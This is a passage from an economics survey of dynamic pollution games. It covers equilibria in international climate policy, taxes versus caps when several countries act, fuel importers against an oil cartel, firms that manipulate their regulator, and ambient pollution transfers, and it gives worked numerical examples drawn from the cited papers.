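Rowat (2007), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, objected that an equilibrium has to cover every stock that a player could bring about, since otherwise some deviations never get tested. Rowat kept only the rules that pass this test. In Dockner and Long's model, continuous non-linear rules then survive only if

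c ≥ (k + r)(k + 2r).

More patient countries meet this condition more easily. In the example, the right side is 0.03 and c is 0.01, so only the linear rule remains.

Jaakkola and Wagener recovered the better outcomes by allowing emissions to jump. In the two-country example, their conditions permit a rule under which each country emits between 0.74 and 0.80 a year until the stock reaches 5.45, about four and a half years after starting from zero. Both then cut at once to 0.27 each, just enough to offset decay. If the stock rises above 5.45, together they emit slightly more than decay removes, and the stock drifts up to about 7.8. Neither country wants to set off that drift, so the stock stays at its cooperative level.

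Each country's payoff from a clean start is then about 3.1, compared with 1.9 under the linear rule and 3.3 under cooperation. It falls short of the cooperative payoff because the countries reach the right stock too quickly. Before the jump, an extra tonne mainly makes everyone cut sooner, so the emitter loses little by emitting it.

Jaakkola and Wagener also calibrated the model to carbon dioxide, with five equal powers and a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. Compared with ignoring the damage, the linear equilibrium achieves a little more than half the gain from full cooperation, while the best equilibria achieve between 80 and 100 per cent. In the best equilibrium starting from roughly today's stock, the powers emit heavily for 13 years and then cut emissions by more than nine tenths all at once.

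No economy could make such a cut in emissions. Jaakkola and Wagener accept that existing power stations and factories make it expensive, but their method handles only one state variable, so it cannot track both the carbon and the equipment. The threat behind the rule may also not be credible. Once the stock had drifted above the target, all the countries would be better off agreeing to start again, and if they expect to do so, the threat of drift no longer deters them.

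The model also doesn't ensure that countries settle on the same rule. It has infinitely many equilibria, and at high stocks some are even worse than the linear one. In these, every country emits heavily because the others do, and no country can reverse the rise in the stock by itself. Partly for this reason, Dockner and Long warned against reading their result as a case for leaving countries alone. Jaakkola and Wagener see climate negotiations as a way to choose a good equilibrium. On that view, the linear equilibrium is a reasonable guess at what happens without talks, and the better ones set an optimistic limit on what talks could achieve without outside enforcement.

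### How each country chooses its instrument

If a country cannot revise its policy for ten years, the game becomes closer to the open-loop one. This helps equally whether the policy is a tax or a cap. Taxes and caps differ once abatement costs are uncertain.

If cost shocks are independent, each country does best by applying Weitzman's slope rule to its own costs and damages, but the result can be bad for all of them. In *Prices vs. Quantities with Multiple Countries*, Mideksa (2019) found that countries facing separate shocks tend to choose prices even though quantities would give higher welfare. Mideksa (2020) calls the reason a "risk externality". A tax lets a country's emissions vary with its costs, and its neighbours share the damage from that variation.

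The linear model from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose two countries emit a gas that vanishes within the year. Each has a marginal abatement cost curve of slope 2, and their costs are subject to independent shocks of plus or minus 2 dollars. Each country's own marginal damage rises by 1.2 dollars for every extra million tonnes that the two emit together. A country that switches from a cap to a tax gains 4 × (2 − 1.2)/8, or 0.4 million dollars a year. But the switch also makes its emissions vary by plus or minus 1 million tonnes, which raises its neighbour's expected damage by 0.6 million dollars. Each country therefore chooses a tax, and each ends up 0.2 million dollars worse off than if both had chosen caps.

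For carbon dioxide, even the global marginal damage curve is nearly flat within a policy period, so adding up the slopes of individual countries' curves changes little. The intercept ratio matters more, and it also depends on other countries because technology spreads across borders.

Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, extended Karp and Traeger's model to two economies that share a stock of carbon. Both face the same lasting technology shocks, and firms adopt only part of each innovation at first. In the simpler version, only the home economy has a climate policy. The larger the foreign economy, the stronger the case for a cap at home. A favourable shock lowers future emissions in both economies, so a larger foreign economy means a larger fall in the future stock and a larger shift in the home damage curve. One step of the derivation leaves out the foreign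 economy's size, but including it would strengthen the result. Faster adoption at home favours a tax, as it does with a single regulator.

In the full version, both economies set policies and react to the stock, and each bears damage in proportion to its size. Berreby and colleagues could solve this version only numerically. If firms adopt a quarter of an innovation at first, a small economy chooses a tax and its large neighbour a cap, while two economies of similar size both choose caps. The larger economy bears more of the damage, so shifts in the damage curve matter more to it. If firms adopt half of an innovation at first, both economies choose caps over a narrower range of sizes, and if firms adopt nearly all of it, both choose taxes.

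Each economy's choice also affects the other's. If the foreign economy uses a tax, its emissions vary with the same shocks as emissions at home, which makes a cap more attractive to the home economy. Within a narrow range of adoption speeds, two equal economies each prefer the instrument that the other has not chosen. One then uses a tax and the other a cap, but the model does not determine which economy uses which.

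The effect of size reverses at some faster rates of adoption, where a very large economy prefers a tax again. The paper is an unfinished draft that leaves out trade between the economies, so its account of how shared shocks favour caps is more reliable than the exact points at which countries switch between taxes and caps.

### When the instrument changes the incentive to free-ride

Countries that join an agreement take one another's damage into account, so they act on a steeper damage curve. In *Prices vs quantities for international environmental agreements*, Kornek and Marschinski (2018) found that this makes a coalition more likely than a country acting alone to prefer a quantity instrument. They also found that uncertainty makes free-riding worse whenever the coalition prefers quantities.

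The two-country example suggests why. The countries would choose caps if they acted together, because their combined damage slope of 2.4 is steeper than the cost slope of 2. A country that leaves and taxes its own firms gains 0.4 million dollars a year from the flexibility, in addition to what it saves by no longer counting its neighbour's damage. The gain from flexibility would not exist without uncertainty.

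The instrument also determines what countries must bargain over. In *Voting on Prices vs Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, Weitzman imagines delegates voting by majority rule on either a single world carbon price, with each country keeping its own revenue, or a total for world emissions, which a formula fixed in advance divides into national permits. A delegate who votes for a higher price accepts higher costs at home in return for emissions cuts everywhere. The same is true of a vote for a lower total once the formula is in place, but countries must first agree on the formula, and each gains by holding out for a larger share of the permits.

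A common price is easier to undo than a cap, however. A government could introduce an agreed carbon tax of 50 dollars a tonne and cut its existing fuel taxes by the same amount, leaving its firms with no new reason to reduce emissions. Under a national cap, the same fuel-tax cut would raise the permit price and leave emissions unchanged. In *Prices vs. Quantities with fiscal cushioning*, Rohling and Ohndorf (2012) add the risk of such offsetting tax cuts to the comparison of prices and quantities. Both instruments still depend on honest reporting of emissions.

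Actual treaties reflect some of the same concern with what a promise requires. *A Herd Mentality in the Design of International Environmental Agreements?* uses an inventory of all international air-pollution agreements. Those that required little beyond the status quo usually specified effort, which includes taxes and technology standards, instead of a level of emissions.

An agreement with no outside enforcer also has to give each country a continuing reason to comply. In *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2021) study countries that meet repeatedly and whose firms invest in green technology before consumers emit. They find that the agreement must regulate investment as well as emissions, even if technology does not spill over between countries. Under a price agreement, countries tax emissions and subsidise investment. Under a quantity agreement,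 more green technology makes a country less tempted to break the cap, so the agreement may have to require more investment than would otherwise be efficient. But a country with plenty of green technology gains little from emitting more, which makes it less willing to retaliate when others cheat. In that case, the agreement has to punish countries for investing too much.

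## Fuel importers against an oil cartel

Countries that agree on a carbon tax or a cap also become one large buyer of fuel. A large seller can respond to their climate policy by changing its price or output. Wirl (2012), in *Global warming*, studies this contest between the governments of fuel-importing countries and a cartel such as OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. The importers can set a price by taxing carbon or a quantity by issuing permits, and the cartel can set either the price of its oil or the amount it sells.

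The model has no uncertainty, so a tax and a cap would be equivalent if the oil came from many small sellers. They differ here only because the cartel responds to them differently.

### A tax against a price

Suppose burning q units of oil a year gives the importers an annual benefit of aq − q²/2. The carbon stock S grows by q each year, never decays, and does the importers cS²/2 of damage a year. The cartel suffers no climate damage, has no extraction costs, and has more oil than will ever be burned. If it charges a price p per unit and the importers add a tax t, consumers buy q = a − p − t.

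Both sides look ahead. Let w be what the importers lose over the whole future when the stock rises by one unit, and let v be what the cartel loses. The cartel loses because a larger stock means higher carbon taxes later.

Another unit of oil benefits the importers as long as consumers value it at more than p + w. A tax of t = w makes consumers stop buying at exactly that point. The cartel earns p − v on each unit, after allowing for the future profits it gives up, so it chooses p to maximise (p − v)(a − p − t). That gives

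p = (a − t + v)/2.

A cartel that ignored the future would leave v out of its pricing and cut its price by half of any tax. Because v is positive, a cartel that considers the future charges more.

The last section's method, with quadratic value functions, gives w and v. In *Carbon Taxes in a Trading World*, Katayama, Long and Ohta (2013) work through a case with a = 5, c = 0.02 and a discount rate of 5 per cent. In equilibrium, the importers' rule is t = 1.11 + 0.311S and the cartel's is p = 3.06 − 0.244S.

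The stock approaches 12.5. At that level, one more unit does damage with a present value of 5, which is as much as the first unit of oil is worth to consumers, so a planner acting for both sides would stop there too. Because extraction costs nothing, the cartel keeps selling as long as consumers will pay more than the tax. Its market power therefore doesn't affect the long-run stock.

Rivalry slows the approach, with the two rivals closing about 7 per cent of the remaining gap each year, compared with about 12 per cent for the planner. The cartel opens with a price of 3.06, although it would charge only 2.5 if there were never going to be a tax, and its price stays above 2.5 for about three years. Wirl calls this pre-emption. By selling less early on, the cartel delays the rise in the tax and collects money that would otherwise go to the importers' treasuries. In an open-loop game, the cartel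 would take the timetable of taxes as fixed, so v would be zero and it would have no reason to pre-empt. Wirl (1995), in *The exploitation of fossil fuels under the threat of global warming*, had already identified pre-emption by making this comparison with the open-loop game.

The contest wastes little in the example. The two sides together gain 20.8, compared with 22.0 under the planner, but two thirds of the gain goes to the cartel. Non-linear rules helped among polluting countries, but here Wirl finds that any non-linear equilibrium leaves both sides worse off than the linear one.

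OPEC may have pre-empted a European tax in 1992. In the first half of that year, it raised its price by 4 dollars a barrel, the same amount as the first step of an energy and carbon tax proposed by the European Economic Community. Dullieux, Ragot and Schubert (2011), in *Carbon tax and OPEC's rents under a ceiling constraint*, repeat this example from earlier work by Wirl and Dockner. A single matching price rise is weak evidence of OPEC's motive.

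### A tax against a supply quota

If the cartel fixes a quantity instead, the oil price adjusts until buyers take all of it, so a higher tax comes out of the cartel's revenue. According to Wirl's 2011 lecture *Prices vs Quantities*, the outcome is the same as if the cartel set a price but the importers had a short-run first move, meaning that they could commit to their current policy before the cartel acts but not to their later policy. Importers who move first know that the cartel will cut its price by half of any tax increase, so they set t = w + q instead of t = w.

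The long-run stock is again 12.5, but there is no longer any pre-emption. With the same numbers as before, the tax starts at 2.5 and the oil price at 1.88. The importers gain 11.7 over the whole future, up from 6.9, and the cartel gains 7.8, down from 13.9. A cartel that expects a carbon tax therefore has good reason to set a price.

The cartel gains nothing from a short-run first move in this contest, because the importers' best response is to set the tax at w regardless of the price the cartel has just announced.

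### Why permits favour the cartel

*Prices versus Quantities* (Nachtigall, 2017) illustrates the problem with permits using a one-period model. Suppose consumers value the third unit of oil at 7 dollars and the importers want them to burn three units. A tax of 4 dollars per unit achieves this, because the cartel's best price is then 3 dollars. The importers collect 12 dollars in tax and the cartel earns 9 dollars.

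Suppose the importers issue three permits instead. Consumers will still pay 7 dollars for the third unit, counting the oil and the permit together. The cartel can charge the full 7 dollars for the oil without losing a sale, because the permits already rule out a fourth unit. The permits become worthless, and the cartel earns 21 dollars. A dominant chip maker could capture the value of compute permits in the same way.

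A permit price acts like a tax that falls whenever the oil price rises. Dullieux and colleagues report that as oil prices climbed between 1998 and 2008, support grew in many member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for floating fuel taxes, which would work the same way. The OECD warned that exporters could then raise their prices without risk, because consumers would not see the increase and would keep buying as before.

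The cartel's response also distorts the importers' choice of cap. In Nachtigall's numerical example, consumers value the Rth unit at 10 − R dollars and each unit does 1 dollar of climate damage. If the cartel takes all the permit revenue, a cap of R is worth R²/2 − R to the importers. This is negative for any cap between zero and 2, then rises until R is 5, the amount the cartel would sell without a climate policy. The importers' best cap is therefore one that has no effect, and it is worth 7.5 dollars to them, compared with 13.5 for the best tax. If the damage were above 2.5 dollars a unit, their best cap would be zero.

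In Wirl's dynamic game, permits can end the oil trade. At a price of p, the importers want to issue a − p − w permits. If they issue a moderate number Q, the cartel charges a − Q. Suppose a is 5 and w is 1. If the importers issue two permits, the cartel charges 3, but the importers then want only one permit. If they issue one, the cartel charges 4 and the importers then want none, so no positive number of permits satisfies both sides.

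Moving first doesn't help the importers. Because they know the cartel will take the permit revenue, they would issue either no permits or the most that the cartel would want to use, and Wirl finds that the larger number fails the conditions for an equilibrium over time. It does help if the cartel moves first by naming a price p. The importers then issue a − p − w permits, and each permit trades at w, which is the same outcome as when the importers set a tax and the cartel sets a price.

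In the last combination, permits against a supply quota, both sides set a quantity, and sales cannot exceed the smaller of the two. The cartel is willing to match any number of permits up to (a − v)/2. If it captures the permit revenue, the importers are left with q²/2 − wq, so they accept its oil only if q is at least 2w. Within a single period, any quantity between 2w and (a − v)/2 would therefore suit both sides. When both sides also take the future into account, Wirl finds no Markov-perfect equilibrium with positive emissions, whichever side moves first.

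The table gives what each side gains over the whole future in the example with a = 5, starting from a stock of zero.

| | Cartel sets a price | Cartel sets a supply quota |
|---|---|---|
| **Importers set a tax** | Importers 6.9, cartel 13.9 | Importers 11.7, cartel 7.8 |
| **Importers issue permits** | No trade, unless the cartel moves first; then the same as with a tax | No equilibrium with trade |

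The importers do at least as well with a tax as with permits, and the cartel does at least as well with a price as with a quota, whatever the other side does. Wirl concludes that both should choose prices, although the importers would do even better if the cartel mistakenly chose a quota.

### Commitments that last

A side that moves first in the short run commits only to its current tax or price. Katayama and colleagues also let one side commit to a rule that ties its tax or price to the stock. If the importers lead, they get 13.6 and the cartel gets 3.3. If the cartel leads, it gets 15.8 and the importers get 2.9. In both cases the leader gains less than the follower loses, so the total falls from 20.8 to 17.0 when the importers lead and to 18.7 when the cartel leads. The ranking was the same at every discount rate Katayama and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

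Neither side can easily make such a promise. The leader's best rule depends on the stock when the rule is chosen, so the leader will want to choose again once the stock has grown. Katayama and colleagues allow only rules that lead to the efficient long-run stock. This restriction removes one reason to revise the rule but does not establish who would enforce it.

### Rival producers and countries outside the contest

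Other producers limit what a real cartel can charge, because they will sell once the price covers their costs. Nachtigall adds shale oil producers whose extraction cost sets a ceiling on the cartel's price. If their cost is 2 dollars a unit in the one-period example, the cartel has to charge 2 dollars and cannot absorb the value of the permits. The importers' best cap is then seven units, the permits sell for 1 dollar each, and a tax of 1 dollar has the same effect.

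The two instruments remain equivalent until the rivals' cost reaches about 3.80 dollars. Above that, the tax does better because the importers can use it to capture some of the cartel's monopoly profit. Permits still sell for 1 dollar until the rivals' cost reaches about 5.13 dollars. Above that, the importers prefer the loose cap of five units, and permits are worthless.

How much a cap costs the importers therefore depends on the price of the next-best source of oil, so cheaper shale weakens the argument against permits. Nachtigall puts shale costs in 2014 at around 70 dollars a barrel, compared with 3 to 20 dollars for OPEC members, and reports that costs in the main shale fields almost halved over the next two years.

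The importers can also protect their revenue by combining the cap with a tax on each unit of oil, or with a minimum permit price. With three permits and a tax of 4 dollars, the cartel can charge no more than 3 dollars. The combination does only as well as a carbon tax alone, since a tax of 4 dollars would limit sales to three units even without the permits.

Most oil-consuming countries belong to neither bloc. *Dynamic Climate Policy with Both Strategic and Non-strategic Agents* (Karp, Siddiqui and Strand, 2016; World Bank working paper, 2013) adds a group of emerging and developing countries that produce and consume fuel but do not act strategically. The importing and exporting blocs each choose between taxes and quotas, and climate damage depends on cumulative emissions. Taxes again do better than quotas for both blocs. The other countries also gain when the importers use a tax, because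 the world fuel price is lower and the importing bloc burns less fuel.

This supports Wirl's conclusion in a less stylised model, though less conclusively than a general proof would. Nachtigall points out that even this small extension kept Karp and colleagues from deriving general results, so they solved the model numerically.

One-period models lead to a similar conclusion. In Strand (2008), *Importer and Producer Petroleum Taxation*, exporters respond to an import quota by raising their own tax, and the importers end up with a looser limit and higher emissions than under a carbon tax. Strand (2010), in *Taxes versus Cap-and-Trade in Climate Policy when only some Fuel Importers Abate*, finds that a carbon tax lowers the exporters' price, and does so by more when a larger bloc imposes it.

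### The carbon tax as an import tariff

A tax that lowers the price of imported oil works partly as a tariff. Liski and Tahvonen (2004), in *Can carbon tax eat OPEC's rents?*, separate the two parts. In the notation above, the importers' tax is the sum of

- the present value of the future damage from one more unit of carbon, and
- the present value of the change in their future oil bills that this unit causes, by changing the cartel's price.

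If the cartel's price rises as the stock grows, burning oil today makes later imports more expensive. The importers then tax oil by more than its climate damage, and the excess is a tariff. If the cartel's price falls as the stock grows, they tax oil by less than its climate damage, and the difference works as an import subsidy.

The example from Katayama and colleagues has a large subsidy. At the start, one more unit of carbon does damage with a present value of 2.86 but lowers the importers' future oil bills by 1.75, so the tax is only 1.11. Early consumers still pay 4.17, more than the 3.52 the planner would charge them, because the cartel's opening price is high.

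Oil in that example costs nothing to extract. Liski and Tahvonen assume that extraction becomes more expensive as the oil runs down, which tends to raise the cartel's price over time. The outcome then depends on how serious the damage is, as Dullieux and colleagues summarise:

| Climate damage | Carbon tax over time | Cartel's price over time |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Falls | Rises |
| Intermediate | Rises | Rises |
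| Large | Rises | Falls |

When pollution does little damage, the importers can take more from the cartel than they lose to the pollution. A climate agreement could then leave them better off than if there were no climate problem to coordinate on. In this case, there would be some basis for OPEC's long-standing complaint that climate policy is an excuse to take its oil revenue.

How far importers can push this is less certain. *Battle for Climate and Scarcity Rents* (Kagan, van der Ploeg and Withagen, 2014) replaces the straight-line demand curve with other shapes. With some of these shapes, the importers set the tariff so high that consumers lose more than the treasury gains. But in a version loosely calibrated to real values, the importers always add some tariff, however severe the damage, so the subsidy in the free-oil example seems unusual.

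*Carbon taxation, OPEC and the end of oil* (Jaakkola, 2019) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by letting the importers invest in a green substitute. The cartel has to keep its price low enough to deter the substitute, and this limit falls as research makes the substitute cheaper. The importers can then credibly promise only carbon taxes that are lower than the climate damage and capture none of the cartel's profit. The tax therefore loses much of the revenue that made it attractive, though this doesn't make permits the better choice.

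### Why both sides used quantities

OPEC began in 1960 with royalties and a reference price, but later turned to output quotas. Among fuel importers, the European Union chose an emissions trading system, and the main climate bill before the US Congress in 2009 would have created another, but it failed. Wirl calls this combination of permits and quotas "the game in town", although it is the only one in which the model has no equilibrium with positive emissions. Wirl expected both sides to return to prices if they became serious about global warming. Five years later, Nachtigall still thought it likely that emissions trading would prevail.

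Oil continued to flow while both sides set quantities, so something in the model must be wrong or missing. Wirl suggests three possibilities: politics, the assumption of a single seller and a single buyer, and the restriction to Markov strategies.

Politics could explain the importers' choice. Nachtigall notes that governments can give firms permits for free, which makes industry less likely to oppose the policy, whereas a carbon tax makes firms pay for every tonne they emit. Some governments also want a fixed limit on emissions because they fear climate tipping points.

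OPEC's structure may better explain its quotas. It is a group of governments that must divide sales among themselves, and a common price would not settle how much each one sells. It also faces competitors outside the group. *Pump it?* (De Cannière, 2025) models the oil market as a cartel with such competitors and describes OPEC as raising prices by slowing production.

Without the Markov restriction, two sides that have traded for decades could each tolerate the other's limits because they fear the consequences of breaking the arrangement. Wirl leaves this possibility to future research.

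The importers' choice was also less clear-cut than the puzzle implies, because they taxed fuel as well as capping emissions. Dullieux and colleagues report that excise tax makes up between a third and a half of the price of unleaded petrol on average, and they suggest that high European fuel taxes may partly be an attempt to capture oil profits. A country with both a fuel tax and an emissions cap already has something close to Nachtigall's combination, so the cartel can take only part of what it could under a cap alone.

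Wirl's model also leaves out private information about abatement costs, which is the reason for comparing taxes and caps. When technology shocks last and spread slowly, this private information can favour a cap, even though the cartel would take some of the permit revenue. The importers would then have to weigh the loss from choosing a tax against the revenue lost to the cartel under a cap, or add a price floor to the cap.

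## Firms that try to move the regulator's next tax or cap

A cartel can influence the importers' carbon tax because it sells so much of their oil. A few large firms inside one country can similarly influence their own regulator. A regulator that revises its policy as it learns about abatement costs has to learn from what firms do, so a large firm can affect what the regulator learns by changing its own behavior.

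When firms are too small to influence the regulator's next tax or cap, revising the policy can work very well. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, find that permits that firms can trade across years lead to the best possible outcome if firms predict policy changes correctly and the government maximises welfare.

### A regulator that takes behaviour at face value

*Dynamic environmental policy with strategic firms* (Moledina, Coggins and colleagues, 2003) studies a regulator that assumes firms are not strategic and resets its policy after seeing how the whole industry behaved in the previous period. Under a tax, the regulator sees how much firms abate. If they abate a lot, it concludes that abatement is cheap and lowers the tax, so strategic firms abate too much. Under a cap with tradable permits, the regulator sees the permit price. If the price is high, it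 concludes that abatement is expensive and issues more permits, so strategic firms try to push the price up.

*Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, by D'Amato and Dijkstra, describes the industry in this model as two firms that receive their permits for free. Both firms have a reason to want a high permit price now, because they want more permits next year. But a high price also earns the firm that sells permits more money, while the firm that buys them has to pay more. Moledina and colleagues find that taxes do better if the low-cost firm sets the permit price, and permits do better if the high-cost firm sets it.

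The factories from the first section show how this can happen. Their gas vanishes within the year. The industry's marginal abatement cost is 24 − 2E dollars a tonne and marginal damage is 6 + E, where E is the industry's emissions in millions of tonnes. Suppose two firms own the factories, with marginal abatement costs of 20 − 4e and 28 − 4e, where e is a firm's own emissions. At the ideal tax of 12 dollars, they emit 2 and 4 million tonnes. The policy lasts two years, and the regulator starts with the ideal tax or cap, so any error comes from manipulation.

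Under the tax, a regulator that sees emissions of E million tonnes in the first year infers that the industry's cost curve is 12 + 2E at its highest point, and sets the second year's tax at 8 + 2E/3. Each extra million tonnes in the first year raises the next tax by 67 cents a tonne. The high-cost firm expects to emit about 4.2 million tonnes in the second year, so an extra tonne now costs it 2.78 dollars in later tax as well as 12 dollars in tax today. For the low-cost firm, the later cost is 1.45 dollars. Together the firms emit 4.94 million tonnes in the first year instead of 6 million, which lowers the second year's tax to 11.29 dollars.

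Under the cap, the regulator gives each firm 3 million permits in the first year. If the first-year permit price is p dollars, it issues 2 + p/3 million in the second year. Suppose one firm sets the first-year price, the other trades as much as it likes at that price, and the second-year market is competitive. If the low-cost firm sets the price, it sells permits and chooses $14.71. If the high-cost firm sets the price, it buys permits and chooses $13.94. It would choose $10.67 if it cared only about the current year, but a higher price now loosens next year's cap, which is worth more to it than cheaper permits now.

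| | What the regulator sees in year one | Emissions in year two (ideal: 6) | Loss to society over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits, high-cost firm names the price | Price of 13.94 instead of 12 | 6.65 | $1.56 million |
| Tax | Emissions of 4.94 instead of 6 | 6.35 | $1.98 million |
| Permits, low-cost firm names the price | Price of 14.71 instead of 12 | 6.90 | $3.06 million |

The ranking matches the one in the paper, but half of it depends on how the second-year price is set. If the same firm set the price in both years, permits would lose another 0.44 million dollars in either case, and permits priced by the high-cost firm would no longer beat the tax.

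### When the target is fixed

Manipulation does less harm if the regulator already knows how much pollution it will accept. It can then raise the tax whenever emissions exceed the target and lower it whenever they fall short, without inferring anything about costs. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, tested a simple rule of this kind:

next tax = current tax + α × (emissions − target).

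The tax keeps moving until emissions equal the target, so strategic firms can change the long-run tax but not long-run emissions. Suppose two identical firms share a target of 6 million tonnes, and each has a marginal abatement cost of 12 dollars there. Let α be 10 cents per million tonnes and the discount rate 5 per cent. If one firm emits an extra million tonnes for one year, the tax is 10 cents higher in every later year. The firm then pays an extra 0.3 million dollars a year on its own 3 million tonnes, or 6 million in present value. Each extra tonne therefore costs it 6 dollars in future tax, so a current tax of 6 dollars is enough to hold it at its share of the target. Firms that ignored the effect of their emissions on future taxes would need a current tax of 12 dollars.

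In the experiment, 160 students at the University of Tennessee played the role of firms. Average emissions in the later rounds matched the target under every version of the rule, but the long-run tax varied widely. Vossler and colleagues attribute this variation to a mix of strategic and short-sighted players. Extra abatement by one firm lowers the tax for all of them, so a firm can do better by leaving the extra abatement to the others.

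Firms can also influence policy through the equipment they buy. D'Amato and Dijkstra model a single firm that decides whether to invest in cleaner technology, and their regulator, unlike Moledina's, knows that the firm may be trying to mislead it. If the regulator sets policy after the firm has invested, cleaner technology brings either a tighter quota, which discourages investment, or a lower tax, which encourages it. For most investment costs, the regulator does better to set a quota before the firm invests but a tax afterwards.

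### A tax that rises with the stock

In the cases so far, firms gain because they can predict how the regulator will react. A regulator with enough information can choose its reaction so that firms, anticipating it, do what is best for society. *Efficiency Inducing Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists* (Benchekroun and Long, 1997) shows how to do this with a tax that depends only on the current stock of pollution.

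In their model, a few identical firms sell the same product, and each unit of output adds one unit to the stock of pollution. The firms tend to produce more than the efficient amount because they ignore the damage from pollution. But they are also large enough to raise the price by holding back output, so the tax has to correct both distortions.

The first case is a monopolist whose production costs nothing. Consumers will pay 10 − q dollars for the qth unit each year. As in the section on countries, a tenth of the stock S decays each year and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The stock causes 0.125S²/2 dollars of damage a year.

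1. The regulator works out what a planner would produce at every stock. Here the answer is 3.75 − 0.25S, so output falls as pollution builds up, and the stock settles at 10.7.
2. It works out how the firm would respond to any tax of the form t = A + BS. The firm produces until 10 − 2q − t + V′(S) = 0, where V′(S) is the change in its future profit from one more unit of stock.
3. It chooses A and B so that the firm's response is the same as the planner's output at every stock.

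The last step uses the method from the section on countries: put the planner's output into the firm's Bellman equation and match the coefficients. For a monopolist with zero-output price a (net of production cost), damage cS²/2 and decay rate k, the result is

t = 2cS/(r + 2k) − a.

In the example, this gives t = S − 10. The tax starts as a subsidy of 10 dollars a unit, reaches zero after nearly eight years, when the stock is 10, and settles at about 71 cents a unit.

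A large subsidy makes the polluting monopolist cut its output from 5 units a year, which it would make without any policy, to 3.75, the planner's choice when the stock is zero. At 3.75 units, selling one more would bring in 2.50 dollars of revenue and 10 dollars of subsidy. But it would also add to the stock, which lowers every later subsidy and raises every later tax. The present value of that loss is 12.50 dollars, which equals the gain, so the firm stops at 3.75.

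Without the subsidy, a rising tax with the same slope would lead the firm to produce far too little. An extra unit costs the firm 12.50 dollars in future payments but does only 6.25 dollars of damage, and the firm already has a reason to hold back output.

With more firms, each has less market power and gives less weight to its own effect on the common tax, so the case for a subsidy weakens. With two firms in the example, each following a Markov strategy, the rule becomes t = 3.10 + 0.44S, which is a tax from the start. Under this rule, the efficient path is a Markov-perfect equilibrium between the two firms.

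The correct tax also depends on whether the firms react to the stock or each commit to a timetable of output. If they commit, the correct tax is 1.25 + 0.50S, which is lower at every stock up to the long-run level than the tax for firms that react. Firms that react need the higher tax because each, like the countries in the linear equilibrium, expects its rival to cut back as the stock grows.

The model has no uncertainty, so it does not show that a tax beats a cap. Benchekroun and Long take no position on that choice, but they mention the danger that a large firm in such an industry might buy most of the permits to drive out its rivals.

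The regulator announces its rule at the start, but it doesn't need a promise that binds it for decades. Martín-Herrán and Rubio prove in *On Coincidence of Feedback and Global Stackelberg Equilibria* that a regulator which chooses the best tax afresh at every moment ends up with the same rule. Their result covers games with a single stock in which each firm makes only one decision and the regulator acts just before the firms at each moment.

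### When the firm can also clean up

When a firm chooses both how much to produce and how much of its emissions to filter, it matters whether the firm or the regulator moves first. Emmanuel Petrakis and Anastasios Xepapadeas showed in 2001 that, when the pollutant does not accumulate, society may benefit if a monopolist moves before the regulator. The monopolist filters more than it otherwise would to get a lower tax, and the lower tax leads it to produce more. Since a monopolist normally produces too little, welfare can be higher than it would be if the regulator could commit to its tax.

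Martín-Herrán and Rubio (2016), in *The Strategic Use of Abatement by a Polluting Monopoly*, find that this benefit disappears if the pollutant accumulates. With a flow pollutant, more filtering today lowers today's marginal damage, so the regulator wants a lower tax. With a stock pollutant, marginal damage depends on the stock that has already built up, which filtering now cannot change. The regulator's best tax is then the same however much the firm filters, so moving first gives the firm no advantage and the outcome is the same as if both acted at once.

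The regulator still loses by not moving first. If it sets the tax before the firm decides how much to filter, it can use a higher tax to encourage filtering. If it sets the tax afterwards, the firm has already made that decision, so the regulator considers only the tax's effect on output. A monopolist's output tends to be too low, which is a reason for a lower tax.

The size of the difference shows up if the monopolist in the example can also filter w units a year at a cost of 2.5w² dollars. The formulas in the paper then give these results, starting from a stock of zero:

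| | Regulator sets the tax before filtering | Regulator sets the tax at the same time or after |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run stock | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| Long-run tax per unit of emissions | $1.31 | −$3.33 (a subsidy) |
| Social welfare, present value | $258 | $250 |
| Firm's profit, present value | $291 | $500 |

Welfare falls by about 3 per cent, while the firm's profit rises by more than two thirds. Martín-Herrán and Rubio prove that welfare falls if the initial stock is zero, and in their numerical examples it also falls from other starting points. The loss shrinks as filtering becomes more expensive, almost to zero when filtering is very expensive, because the tax then has little effect on filtering.

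An emission tax may be of little use, even to a regulator that moves first, if filters last for years. *Second-Best Taxation for a Polluting Monopoly with Abatement Investment* (Martín-Herrán and Rubio, 2018) models a firm that builds up filtering capacity over time, and more capacity lowers the tax. When marginal damage rises with the stock of pollution, the tax ended as a subsidy in every simulation, however severe the damage. When marginal damage is constant, a constant tax is still the best policy if the damage is large enough. Martín-Herrán and Rubio conclude that an emission tax does not look like a good way to control pollution in highly concentrated markets such as electricity.

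That conclusion depends on the regulator having only one instrument to address both market power and pollution. In the 2016 model, the regulator could use an output subsidy for market power and an emission tax equal to the marginal damage for pollution. The emission subsidies in these models are therefore a reason to tackle monopoly separately, but only a weak reason to stop taxing pollution.

### When nobody can see individual emissions

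A regulator can often measure the pollution in a lake without knowing which farm it came from. The regulator can still make every farm's payment depend on the total, which economists call an ambient transfer. In *Dynamic nonpoint-source pollution control policy*, Athanassoglou (2010) designs transfers that depend on the gap between the actual pollution stock and a target path.

Suppose a farm emitting at its target level would gain 12 dollars by emitting one more tonne. With the same decay and discount rates as before, the regulator charges each farm 1.80 dollars a year for every tonne the stock is above its target, and pays each farm the same amount for every tonne it is below. An extra tonne then costs the farm that emits it 1.80/(0.05 + 0.10), or 12 dollars in present value. No farm gains by exceeding its target, so the stock stays on its target path and nobody pays anything. This is a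 Markov-perfect equilibrium, and Athanassoglou proves a similar result for a wide class of models, including some in which the pollution also harms the polluters.

The stock can change randomly, for example after heavy rain. If the regulator wants constant emissions, the payments in each direction still cancel out on average. If it wants emissions to fall when the stock is high, which is usually more efficient, firms pay more than they receive on average, and the difference grows as the stock becomes more volatile.

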